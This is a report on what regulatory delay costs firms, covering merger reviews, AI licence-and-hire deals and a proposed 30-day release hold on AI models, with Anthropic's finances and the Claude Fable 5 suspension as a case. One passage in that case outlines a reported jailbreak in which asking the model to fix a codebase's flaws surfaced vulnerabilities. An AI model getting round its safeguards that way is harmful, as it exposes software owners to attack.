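While a buyer waits, the target may become worth more than the agreed price. *The Real Effects of Uncertainty on Merger Activity* (Dam, 2016) summarises Dam's research with Vineet Bhagwat and Jarrad Harford on deals for listed targets. These deals took 126 days on average to complete, and in two-thirds of them the target's value as an independent firm moved by more than 10% before the deal closed.

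The risk falls mainly on the buyer, because the target's shareholders can vote a deal down while the buyer usually has to go through with it. Deals were much more likely to collapse when share prices in the target's industry rose, but no more likely when those prices fell. Firms also announced fewer deals when markets were volatile, and the drop was larger when antitrust review might extend the wait. The researchers found no such link for private targets, whose owners can commit to the deal at signing.

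The target's freedom to leave works like an option, so Black–Scholes, a standard option-pricing formula, roughly estimates its cost to the buyer. Suppose a target is worth $100 million on its own and the buyer offers $142 million, which matches the average premium in Fidrmuc and colleagues' sample. Assume the target's value has a volatility of 40% a year, enough to reproduce Dam's two-thirds figure.

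Ignoring interest, the right to leave is worth about $0.8 million over a four-month wait and $4.9 million over twelve months. The extra eight months therefore cost the buyer an average of about $0.5 million a month, or 0.37% of the price. The first few months cost little because the target's value would have to rise by 42% before leaving became profitable. The target's shareholders gain what the buyer loses, so this risk adds little to the two firms' combined cost of delay.

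### Paying more for a faster deal

Some buyers accept a higher price to close sooner. *How do Acquirers Choose between Mergers and Tender Offers?* (Offenberg and Pirinsky, 2015) compares 213 mergers with 95 tender offers announced from 2007 to 2010, all of which closed. The tender offers closed 35 to 65 days sooner, and buyers paid higher premiums in them. About 38% of the tender offers had a competing bidder, compared with 14% of the mergers, which suggests that buyers paid more partly to avoid losing the target to a rival.

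Dividing the extra premium by the time saved would still give a misleading price per month. In Offenberg and Pirinsky's model, the target also infers from a tender offer that other firms may want to buy it, so it asks for more.

### Merger arbitrage spreads

After a cash offer, the target's shares usually trade slightly below the offer price, and the gap is called the merger arbitrage spread. Arbitrageurs buy the shares hoping to collect the full price at closing. The spread compensates them for both the wait and the risk that the deal fails.

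Let P be today's share price, O the offer and B the price the shares would fall to if the deal failed. Let q be the chance that it closes, t the wait in years and r the yearly return that investors require. Then

P × (1 + r × t) = q × O + (1 − q) × B

Suppose the offer is $50, the shares trade at $47, and they would fall to $35 if the deal failed. If investors require 4% a year and expect to wait a year, the left-hand side is $48.88, so q is 92.5%. Of the $3 spread, $1.88 compensates investors for the wait and $1.12 for the risk of failure.

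If investors expect to wait only six months, the same $47 share price implies an 86% chance of closing, and only $0.94 of the spread compensates them for the wait. The spread therefore has the same identification problem as the reverse termination fee. An outsider can't use it to work out the odds of closing without knowing the expected wait, or vice versa.

The required return is also uncertain. *Market Returns and Interim Risk in Mergers* reports that firms tend to cancel deals when the stock market crashes, although Dam's research found no such effect when prices in the target's industry fell. If arbitrageurs lose money when their other investments do badly too, they will want a return above ordinary interest. With a required return of 6% and a one-year wait, the chance of closing in the example rises to almost 99%.

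Comparing spreads across deals doesn't solve the problem either. *Merger Deal Tightness* reports that deals whose terms bind the buyer more strongly have smaller spreads, but those deals are also more likely to close and close faster.

Even if the odds were known, the spread would be a poor measure of what delay costs the companies. In the one-year example, an extra month of waiting at the same odds lowers the share price by about 15 cents, or 0.3% of the offer. That drop is one month of the return investors require, so, like a ticking fee, it leaves out the buyer's own losses.

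### Priority review vouchers

Drug companies can buy a faster review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to finish a standard review in ten months and a priority review in six. It gives priority review vouchers to companies that develop certain drugs, such as treatments for rare childhood diseases. According to an FDA notice in the Federal Register, a company can use its voucher on another drug or sell it, and buyers can resell it until it is used. A voucher shortens the FDA's target review time but doesn't change the evidence the FDA requires, so its price separates the cost of delay from the risk of refusal better than any merger term does.

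Voucher prices rose through late 2025 and early 2026. Abeona sold a priority review voucher for $155 million in June 2025, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Congress Reauthorizes Pediatric Priority Review Voucher Program in FY2026 Budget*. Jazz later sold its voucher for $200 million, the highest price in almost a decade, according to BioSpace's *Jazz sells priority review voucher for $200M*. In February 2026 Cyprium agreed to sell one for $205 million, according to Global Genes' *Cyprium to Sell PRV for $205 Million* (2026). Fierce Pharma, a trade news site, called Rocket's $180 million sale in April a "slight cooling", but Denali received $195 million in June, according to ChemDiv's *FDA Priority Review Voucher* (2026).

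Dividing these prices by the four months saved gives $39 million to $51 million a month. This is probably the least a month is worth to the buyer, which would not have paid more than it expected to gain. The buyer also risks the FDA rejecting the drug. If the drug has an 85% chance of approval, a $195 million voucher saves 3.4 months on average, so the buyer pays about $57 million for each month saved.

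For most drugs, though, the price probably overstates the cost of delay. Only a company with a very valuable drug would pay $195 million to launch it four months earlier. Estimates from signed mergers have the opposite bias, because firms that would lose the most from waiting tend not to sign.

A voucher's price also depends on how many are for sale. Barrie (2025), in *Bavarian Nordic nets $160m from priority review voucher sale*, noted that prices had risen over the previous year. Congress had let the voucher programme for rare childhood diseases lapse, and lawyers quoted in Fierce Pharma's *Bavarian Nordic's $160M FDA speedy review voucher sale shows prices keep rising* suggested that this could make the remaining vouchers more valuable. The price rose by almost a third between Abeona's sale and Cyprium's, although the time a voucher saves had not changed.

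Competition can also raise the price of a voucher. Before the drug company Knight sold one to Gilead for $125 million in 2014, Knight's chief executive said that a large company might want a voucher to catch up with a rival, or to stop a rival from getting it (RAPS, *Gilead makes record-setting purchase*). He was hoping to sell, but if he was right, part of the price reflects the value of delaying a competitor.

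### Early termination

Companies whose mergers raise no concerns can ask the agencies to end the waiting period early. The agencies stopped granting most of these requests in February 2021, citing the change of administration, the pandemic and a record number of filings. Two FTC commissioners objected that this would delay harmless deals, according to Akin Gump's *FTC and DOJ Announce Temporary Suspension of Early Termination Grants*. The agencies began granting them again in February 2025. They granted 29% of requests in fiscal 2025, which included four months of the suspension, compared with 73–81% in earlier years, according to American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back* (2026).

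The suspension looks like a natural experiment because it made harmless deals wait longer for reasons unrelated to their merits, but no published study seems to have used it to estimate what the extra weeks cost firms.

Older evidence suggests the effect on listed companies would be small. In Fidrmuc and colleagues' sample, the agencies granted some deals early termination within about 12 days of filing. But these deals took as long to complete as those that waited the full 30 days, and share prices did not react significantly to either outcome. Offenberg and Pirinsky note that preparing for a shareholder vote usually takes about two months, so most of these companies could not have closed sooner.

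A private deal with no vote to wait for could be delayed by the full 18 days. On a $1 billion purchase, that delay costs about $2.5 million in interest at 5% a year, and about $120,000 at 0.25%, the upper end of the Federal Reserve's target when the suspension began. Any further cost would be hard to detect because private firms have no share price. The suspension was also incomplete, since the agencies still ended some waiting periods early after an investigation, according to Competition Policy International's *DOJ, FTC agree some early merger clearances allowed*.

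### Which measures agree

| Measure | Share of deal price per month | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ticking fees | Mostly 0.2–0.5% | Close to interest on the price |
| Arbitrage spread (worked example) | 0.3% | Depends on the return investors require |
| Target's right to leave (worked example) | 0.37% | The target gains what the buyer loses |
| Fall in buyer's shares after a second request | About 2% | Includes remedies and the risk of failure |
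| Lost developer output (worked example) | 0.05% | May continue after closing |
| Priority review voucher | None ($39–51 million a month) | Price reflects scarcity and rivalry |

Ticking fees and arbitrage spreads give similar figures almost by construction, since both are mostly a return on the target shareholders' money. The estimated cost of the target's right to leave is similar for a different reason, but it depends heavily on the assumed premium and volatility. Of these measures, only the fall in buyers' share prices could include the savings and new products a buyer loses by waiting. It is best treated as a loose upper limit on the cost of delay for deals that receive a second request.

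Voucher prices come from a different kind of business and cannot be expressed as a share of a deal price. In dollars, they fall between TEGNA's ticking fee of at most $28 million a month and Paramount's of $209 million a month, but that reflects the size of the two deals more than any agreement about the cost of delay.

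## How do firms arrange deals to avoid the waiting period?

Firms avoid the waiting period either by arranging a deal that they do not have to report to regulators, or by closing before approval and risking a fine. If they do this to avoid a review, what they give up is evidence of how much they expected the review to cost.

### Licensing the technology and hiring the staff

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires firms to report large purchases of voting shares or assets. A company that hires a start-up's engineers buys neither. US practice generally treats an exclusive licence as an asset purchase, but not a non-exclusive licence, under which the start-up can still use the technology and license it to others. A large company can therefore hire the people who built a product and take a non-exclusive licence to use it without filing.

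Microsoft made such a deal in March 2024 with Inflection, the developer of a chatbot called Pi. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) describes its parts in the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024):

- Microsoft hired nearly all of Inflection's team, including two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan.
- It paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology.
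- It paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
- It increased an existing line of credit to Inflection.
- It agreed to lend some of the engineers back to Inflection for a transition period.

If Microsoft had bought all of Inflection, it would not have needed the waiver or the loan of staff. The CMA's published decision leaves out the sums, but MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* puts the deal at $650 million. Google made a similar deal in 2024 with Character.AI, another chatbot company, and hired its founders.

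Meta's deal with Scale AI, which labels training data for AI developers, used shares instead of a licence. Meta bought 49% of the company in non-voting shares, which fall outside the Act, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta. Reported prices range from $14.3 billion (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*) to $14.8 billion (Reuters, carried by Daily Sabah, 2025). Meta's cash flow for the quarter ending 30 June already included the payment, according to a summary by the software firm VectorShift.

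Nvidia's deal with Groq is the largest of the four. Groq designs chips for inference, which means running trained AI models. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* records $13.0 billion paid at closing and another $4 billion due within a year. Nvidia received a non-exclusive licence and hired some of Groq's employees, but bought no shares, customer contracts or existing products. IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025) reports that Groq's founder and its president were among those who moved, and that Groq stayed independent under a new chief executive.

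| Deal | Announced | Sum | What the large company obtained | Time from announcement to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection | 19 March 2024 | Reportedly $650 million | Non-exclusive licence and nearly all the staff | Same day |
| Meta–Scale AI | 12 June 2025 | $14.3–14.8 billion | 49% non-voting stake and the chief executive | At most 18 days |
| Nvidia–Groq | 24 December 2025 | $17 billion | Non-exclusive licence and most of the engineers | Within a week |

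### Why the companies chose these structures

Microsoft told the CMA that it had not wanted to buy Inflection outright because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and had no use for Pi, its users or its trademark. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this account "to an extent" but also pointed to other motives, which the published decision leaves out. If Microsoft's account is complete, the company would have chosen the same structure without merger review, so the deal is not evidence of what delay costs.

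Regulation seems to have mattered more to Meta. The Decoder's *Meta invests $14B in Scale AI, acquires 49% stake* (2025) relays a CNBC report that Meta chose the structure to avoid the regulatory risks of a full acquisition. But Meta also had a commercial reason not to take control, because Scale's customers included Microsoft and OpenAI, which would not want a competitor to see their data. Google decided to stop using Scale anyway, according to InnovationAus' *Meta's US$14.8b Scale AI deal latest test of data partnerships*.

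Nvidia's accounts suggest that it paid mostly for people. It valued Groq's existing technology at $2.5 billion and recorded the other $14.4 billion, about 85% of the total, as goodwill, the amount a buyer pays above the value of a business's identifiable assets. Nvidia attributes the goodwill mainly to the workforce and the future development of the technology. But The Spokesman-Review's *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal queried by Warren, Blumenthal* quotes an Nvidia spokesperson as saying that the company "did not acquire Groq". Both positions can be correct, because accounting rules and antitrust law define an acquisition differently.

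Nvidia clearly benefited from moving quickly, whatever its motives. In March 2026, less than three months after the deal, its chief executive announced a computing platform that used Groq's technology, whereas even the fastest review with a second request takes nearly four months. The CMA's general explanation for such haste is that an AI firm's products and know-how can go out of date quickly without its expert staff.

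### How the authorities responded

In Britain firms do not have to notify a merger before closing, and the CMA can investigate completed mergers. It opened its inquiry into Microsoft and Inflection on 16 July 2024, four months after the announcement. The deal counted as a merger only if at least part of Inflection's activities came under Microsoft's control with enough continuity to carry on. The CMA found that this had happened, because the team was continuing Inflection's plans for consumer products inside Microsoft. It added that hiring a team with the relevant know-how might count even if the buyer obtained nothing else.

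The CMA cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. By then Microsoft had employed the team for more than five months, so the merger review did not delay the deal.

US authorities have taken longer to act. Groq did not file its agreement for antitrust review. In January 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said his agency was examining whether firms structured such deals to escape scrutiny. In March, Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Nvidia that the Groq deal "appears to be structured to evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators".

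The Justice Department had opened an investigation by September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq*. Its anonymous sources said that the department had sent Nvidia a formal demand for information and might fine the company or find no wrongdoing, but would probably not undo the deal. Nvidia called the deal an example of "the American system working as designed". Groq still sells cloud computing and was raising $350 million in August, partly from Nvidia, which makes it harder to argue that Nvidia left Groq without a functioning business.

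A fine for failing to notify would be small next to the deal. The maximum under US law was $53,088 per day of violation in 2025. Nine months at that rate would cost about $14.5 million, less than 0.1% of what Nvidia paid. The Legal 500's *US M&A Activity* (2026) reports a penalty of similar size, $12 million, against Edwards and Genesis for breaking the notification rules. The larger risk is that an agency sues over the harm to competition, which it can do whether or not the deal needed a filing.

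### Closing early: Illumina and Grail

Illumina took a greater legal risk when it bought Grail, which it was already paying $35 million a month to keep running. The $8 billion deal fell below the turnover thresholds for review by the European Commission or any member state. But in March 2021 the Commission published guidance inviting national authorities to refer such deals to it, and it then began reviewing this one. European law forbids firms to close a merger while the Commission is reviewing it. This rule is called the standstill obligation, and breaking it is called gun-jumping.

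The merger agreement with Grail required Illumina to close by the end of 2021 or owe a $300 million termination fee, according to MedCity News. Illumina completed the purchase in August 2021, while the European Commission was still conducting its in-depth investigation. The Commission prohibited the merger on 6 September 2022, more than eight months after the deadline, so Illumina could not have waited for the decision unless Grail had agreed to a later date.

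In July 2023 the Commission fined Illumina €432 million, the legal maximum of 10% of its turnover (Willkie 2023), and Grail a symbolic €1,000. It found that Illumina had "strategically weighed up the risk of a gun-jumping fine" against the break-up fee (Mondaq, *Illumina and GRAIL violated European merger law*). According to the Commission's announcement, Illumina had also considered the profits it could make by closing early, even if it later had to sell Grail (Willkie 2023).

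The finding gives one side's view of Illumina's reasoning, but the arithmetic makes it plausible. The fine was worth about $476 million when the Commission imposed it. If Illumina was sure to miss the deadline and owe $300 million by waiting, closing early had the lower expected cost as long as it put the chance of such a fine below 63%. Any value in owning Grail would raise that threshold. Illumina disputed the Commission's right to review the deal, so it could reasonably have thought a fine unlikely to survive.

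On 3 September 2024 the EU's highest court sided with Illumina, ruling that the Commission may not accept a referral from a national authority that has no power to review the merger itself (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Illumina-Grail merger*, 2024). Three days later, the Commission withdrew the prohibition, the order to sell Grail and the fine, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright.

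But Illumina had already divested Grail in June 2024 under the Commission's order, and Wilson Sonsini's *Illumina/Grail* calls the judgment a "somewhat pyrrhic victory". The judgment came three years after the early closing and almost four years after the agreement. A firm that closes early avoids the contractual deadline, but it may own the target for years without knowing whether it can keep it.

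The case provides little evidence about the monthly cost of delay, because Illumina faced a deadline that would have turned a late approval into a failed deal. The fee and the loss of Grail are both costs of refusal. A later outside date might have removed much of the reason to close early.

### What avoidance costs

Meta gave up the most control. Its payment valued Scale at more than $29 billion, but it received no votes and a claim on only 49% of the profits. Nvidia did not get Groq's cloud business or exclusive rights to its technology, so a rival could license it too. Both firms accepted the risk that an authority might investigate after they had paid.

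The deal may have given Nvidia a tax advantage. Nvidia can deduct the goodwill from the deal, which a buyer of a company's shares usually cannot do. At the 21% federal rate, deducting $14.4 billion saves about $3.0 billion over the fifteen years that US law normally allows. Groq and its shareholders may have owed more tax in return, because a company generally pays tax on licence income and its shareholders pay again when they receive the money. They would presumably have asked for a higher price to cover it.

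At the ticking-fee rates of 0.2–0.5% a month, a 9.9-month review of a $17 billion purchase would have cost Groq's shareholders roughly $340 million to $840 million. Nvidia would have gone those months without Groq's engineers, a loss for which there is no public figure.

Even a reliable estimate of what a buyer gave up to avoid a review would measure the whole expected loss from the review, including the risk of refusal as well as the delay. Suppose a buyer gives up $1 billion to escape a ten-month wait. If it was certain of approval, avoiding the wait must have been worth at least $100 million a month to it. If it saw a 30% chance of a refusal that would have cost it $2 billion, that risk accounts for $600 million of the loss. Assuming delay is costly only when the deal is approved, the remaining $400 million lowers the minimum to about $57 million a month. If the buyer preferred the structure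 for its own sake, as Microsoft said it did, avoiding the review cost it nothing, and the deal sets no lower limit on the cost of delay.

### When avoidance works

Firms can avoid a hold when the rule doesn't cover a close substitute for what they want to do. The licence-and-hire deals worked because most of what the buyers wanted was the knowledge of a few hundred people, who were free to change jobs. Standard General could not have got TEGNA's television stations by hiring TEGNA's managers, because it needed the broadcast licences. A buyer that needs factories, aircraft or licences has little choice but to notify regulators and wait. Whether firms can avoid a release hold likewise depends on what counts as a release and which models the rule covers.

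Authorities can also change the definition, with mixed success. The CMA applied its existing law to the hiring of a team, but the Commission lost in court when it tried to review smaller mergers. In the United States, a judge struck down an expanded notification form this year, and the agencies are considering a replacement, according to Mogin Law's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers*. A longer form would not have affected the Groq deal, because only firms that have to notify fill it in. It might also push more firms towards structures that need no filing.

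On 23 July 2026 the Justice Department brought back a procedure in which firms answering some second requests first hand over a small set of priority documents. After reading these, the department can close the case, narrow its request or require a full response. The Legal 500 suggests that some reviews are already finishing sooner. If that lasts, buyers have less to gain from giving up votes or exclusive rights to avoid a review.

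## What does a month's delay cost an AI developer?

A release hold keeps a developer from earning revenue on a new model, but the developer may recover some of that revenue later. How much it loses permanently depends mostly on whether its next model and its rivals' models are delayed too.

### Postponed revenue and lost revenue

Suppose a finished model will bring in revenue beyond what the developer's older models earn. Customers take time to switch, so this extra revenue rises evenly from zero to $20 million a day over 60 days. It stays at that level until a successor replaces the model on day 180. The model adds $3.0 billion in total.

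Now suppose a government holds the model for 30 days and the successor still arrives on its original date. The model then has 150 days on sale and adds $2.4 billion in revenue. The hold shortens the model's time on sale by a sixth but cuts its extra revenue by a fifth, because customers still need 60 days to switch and the lost days come from the end, when the model earns the most per day.

If the successor and every later model also arrive 30 days late, no model loses time on sale, and the delayed model still adds $3.0 billion over its full 180 days. At 5% interest, receiving that money a month late costs about $12 million, compared with a $600 million loss when the successor's date is fixed. Revenue from later models would also come a month late, which would add to the interest cost over time.

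A surprise hold on one model probably shortens its time on sale, because the developer can keep training the successor during the hold and release it on the original date. Under a standing rule that holds every model for 30 days, the successor is delayed too, so each model keeps its full time on sale.

The successor's date may also depend on whether the developer can use the held model internally. The 30 days in the June executive order come before release to outside partners, so internal use can presumably continue. This matters a lot to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The amount of code is a poor measure of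 research progress. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models help build their successors faster. If that is right, a hold that also barred internal use would delay every later model, while any rival not covered by the rule continued its work.

### How much of a lead a hold takes

Epoch AI, a research institute, counted 17 changes of lead among AI models between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about 49 days. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are on average about four months behind the leading models. The table compares both leads with holds of 14, 30 and 90 days, lengths that have come up in proposals.

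| Length of hold | Share of a seven-week lead | Share of a four-month lead over open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 29% | 11% |
| 30 days | 61% | 25% |
| 90 days | All of it, with 41 days to spare | 74% |

These percentages assume that the rival model that ends the lead is released on the same date with or without the hold. In that case, a 30-day hold shortens the developer's lead by at most 30 days, and by less if its previous model was already in front. But half of all leads last less than seven weeks, and a 30-day hold would eliminate a three-week lead. If the rival must also wait 30 days, the new model keeps its full lead.

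Models keep selling after a rival overtakes them, so lost leadership time is not the same as lost revenue. Hürriyet Daily News reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Six months is nearly four times the median lead, so much of that revenue probably came from models that were no longer the best available. Customers also care about price and terms of use. On Vercel, a platform that routes requests to many AI models, open models processed more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April, yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending.

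The loss could also be larger than the leadership figures imply, because a customer who moves to a rival during a 30-day hold may stay there for a year.

Open-weight models add to the pressure on prices. Hürriyet Daily News cites Morningstar's estimate that the price of processing the same amount of text at the same level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents, or roughly 15% a month. The best model can avoid some of this decline until a competitor sells one that performs as well. Delaying its launch by a month shortens that period by a month.

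That holds only if open-weight developers catch up through their own research. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint thinks these probably include other AI developers who train their models on Claude's answers. These developers can't copy a model before its release, so a 30-day hold also delays their catching up by 30 days.

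### What a new model adds to revenue

Anthropic's prospectus gives the most detailed public figures on an AI developer's finances. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, ahead of an initial public offering (IPO), and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing costs | Operating result |
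|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | Loss of $1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | Profit of $974 million |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.8 billion | Loss of $567 million |

Revenue for the first two quarters comes from Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), and third-quarter revenue and the last two operating results come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The computing costs are estimates based on three published figures. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) gives computing costs of $8.95 billion for the first half of the year. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) puts them at 48% of sales in the second quarter. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that they rose by $14.4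 billion, or 329%, in the nine months to September, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion.

Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $71 billion on 30 September and $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. The October figure is about $222 million a day.

Combining this with the 80% of revenue that comes from recent models would put more than $5 billion at risk from a 30-day hold, which would overstate the loss. If a customer moves $1,000 of monthly work from one Claude model to the next, the new model's revenue goes up by $1,000 but Anthropic's total doesn't change. During a hold, most of these customers would presumably have kept paying for the older model.

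Growth in total revenue is a better guide to what a new model adds, although it has other causes too. The analyst Henry Blodget calculated that Anthropic's revenue grew 88% in February and only 4% in September, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contributed a lot to the February growth. A new model can also reduce revenue per task, since one that Anthropic launched in September did the same work 40% more cheaply than its predecessor.

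Revenue that a new model would have added during a hold is more likely to be lost than postponed. The Irish Times reports that 83% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from usage and little from regular subscriptions. Customers who do a month's programming with a rival's model won't usually pay Anthropic to redo it with Claude. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that many customers also have no long-term contract, and that five customers supply about a quarter of the company's revenue.

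### Costs that continue during a hold

Anthropic has to pay for most of its computing power whether or not it has a new model to sell. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that by the November filing the company had committed to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all on computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. That is about $5.9 billion a month, not far below its monthly revenue of $6.75 billion at October's run rate.

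Few of these contracts are flexible enough to help with a short hold. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month to use its chips and that, from early 2027, Anthropic can end the contract with 90 days' notice. A 30-day hold would end long before the notice period did.

Adding these bills to the lost revenue would overstate the cost of the hold, since Anthropic would have paid them anyway. They matter because they limit how much the company can save while it waits. Suppose a new model would have earned $900 million in a month and needed $500 million of computing power. If the developer has already paid for that power and can't use it elsewhere, the hold costs it $900 million. If it can avoid buying the power, the hold costs $400 million.

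Anthropic could probably offset some of the cost of a delay. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the third-quarter loss to $5 billion of short-term computing power, and a developer that knew a hold was coming might buy less of it. Because computing power is scarce, Anthropic could also use spare chips for older models or for training. It also spent 19% of its first-half revenue on sales, marketing and distribution partners, and it would save the partners' share of any sale that didn't happen.

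Anthropic can afford to wait for postponed revenue. It had about $132 billion in cash and easily sold investments at the end of June, enough to cover more than 22 months of its commitments at next year's rate. A smaller developer might have to raise money during the delay, with no new product to show investors.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The closest real case is the forced withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the company received a US export-control directive, an order under the laws that restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued it.

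The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, which it called the only way to be sure of complying. It kept its other models running, including Claude Opus 4.8.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said a demonstration it reviewed had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It objected to "recalling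 a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow weakness.

David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that he expected the two sides to settle within 48 hours. Anthropic restored access from 1 July, after nineteen days.

Customers could fall back on Opus 4.8, but some had to do more than switch models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that companies might need controls on any internal tool or automated agent that sent data to a restricted model, because a foreign employee's use of the model could count as an export. Companies could still need those controls after access returned, and could need them for later models that the government considered a security risk.

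Anthropic apologised to customers in its statement but did not mention refunds. There seems to be no public figure for refunds, lost sales or customers who left.

Some customers may have left Anthropic because of the suspension, but the quarterly results don't distinguish them from customers who left for other reasons. Eighteen of the suspension's nineteen days fell in the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled and Anthropic made its first operating profit. Growth slowed to about 45% in the third quarter, after Fable 5 had returned. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown partly on strong competition and on customers' dislike of several Claude models. He also mentions Anthropic's rule of keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days.

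Anthropic's revenue averaged $127 million a day in the second quarter and $184 million a day in the third. If Fable 5 had caused the whole increase, nineteen days without it would have cost Anthropic about $1.1 billion. The true figure is probably much lower, because revenue was already growing quickly before Fable 5. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* argues that customers could not have come to depend on the model in three days, and that two run-rate figures taken two and a half months apart can't isolate the effect.

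The suspension might also have made it harder to raise money. After the order, FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its IPO by 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. It said Anthropic would have to disclose to investors that the government could switch off its best product at short notice. But Anthropic published a price range on 10 November, so any delay to the sale was probably short.

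A hold before release should be easier on customers than this was, because they would not yet have built anything on the model and the developer would know roughly when the wait would end. The developer could also schedule its marketing and short-term computing around that date, which Anthropic had no chance to do on the evening of 12 June.

A hold might even save money if it prevented some withdrawals. Anthropic's prospectus lists the possible need to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense" as a risk, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). If a withdrawal cost $1.1 billion and a hold reduced its probability by ten percentage points, the hold would save the developer $110 million on average. But the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release and suspended the model anyway,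 so testing before release doesn't guarantee that a model will stay available.

### Estimating the cost of a 30-day hold

The estimates below are for a surprise hold on one Anthropic model, with revenue at October's run rate and the successor's release date unchanged. For another developer, they would scale with its revenue.

The largest uncertainty is how much revenue the new model would add. The low case uses September's 4% growth, the middle case uses October's 14% rise in run rate, and the high case uses the 45% growth over the whole third quarter. Other factors also contributed to this growth, so all three estimates are more likely to be too high than too low.

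In the low case, the hold also overlaps with safety testing the developer would have done anyway, so it adds only 10 days to the wait. The 10 days are a guess, but Anthropic did spend weeks testing Fable 5 with governments and outside groups before launch. In the high case, some existing customers leave for a rival and come back after 90 days. The share who leave is also a guess.

If the hold instead pushed back every later model by a month, the developer would lose a month's interest on nearly everything it expected to earn. At the top of the November price range, investors would value Anthropic at about $1.02 trillion, and a month's interest on that at 5% is $4.2 billion. Merger ticking fees of 0.2–0.5% of the price a month are based on the same reasoning. The $4.2 billion overstates the cost to Anthropic, because the models already on sale would keep earning.

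| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue before the new model | $222 million a day | $222 million a day | $222 million a day |
| Days the hold adds to the wait | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Extra revenue from the new model | 4% | 14% | 45% |
| Costs saved, as a share of lost revenue | 19% | 19% | None |
| Existing customers who leave | None | None | Those who supply 5% of revenue, for 90 days |
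| **Cost of the hold** | **$70 million** | **$750 million** | **$4.0 billion** |
| Cost as a share of 30 days' revenue | 1% | 11% | 60% |

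## How have AI developers responded to release holds?

A 30-day release hold might cost a developer of Anthropic's size from $70 million to $4 billion. Developers' responses to holds in 2026 may help narrow that range, much as a merging firm's decision to wait or abandon the deal sets a limit on its cost of delay. Some lobbied for shorter holds, and by November some were delaying their own models. The delays are better evidence of what a hold costs than the lobbying is, because a company gives nothing up by asking for a shorter hold.

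### Bargaining over the May draft

In May 2026 the White House was preparing an order under which developers would voluntarily share advanced models with the government before launch. One version allowed up to 90 days. Gold and Holmes report in *White House postpones executive order on AI* that some of the companies involved, which they do not name, wanted a shorter period, such as 14 days. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the signing that day, saying the order "could've been a blocker" when the United States was leading China.

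Press accounts differ on who persuaded Trump not to sign the AI safety order. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had phoned him to warn that reviews would slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. Musk called this false and said Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Meta said the same about Zuckerberg, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Politico's account focuses on Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March. Sacks had at first signalled that he could accept the draft.

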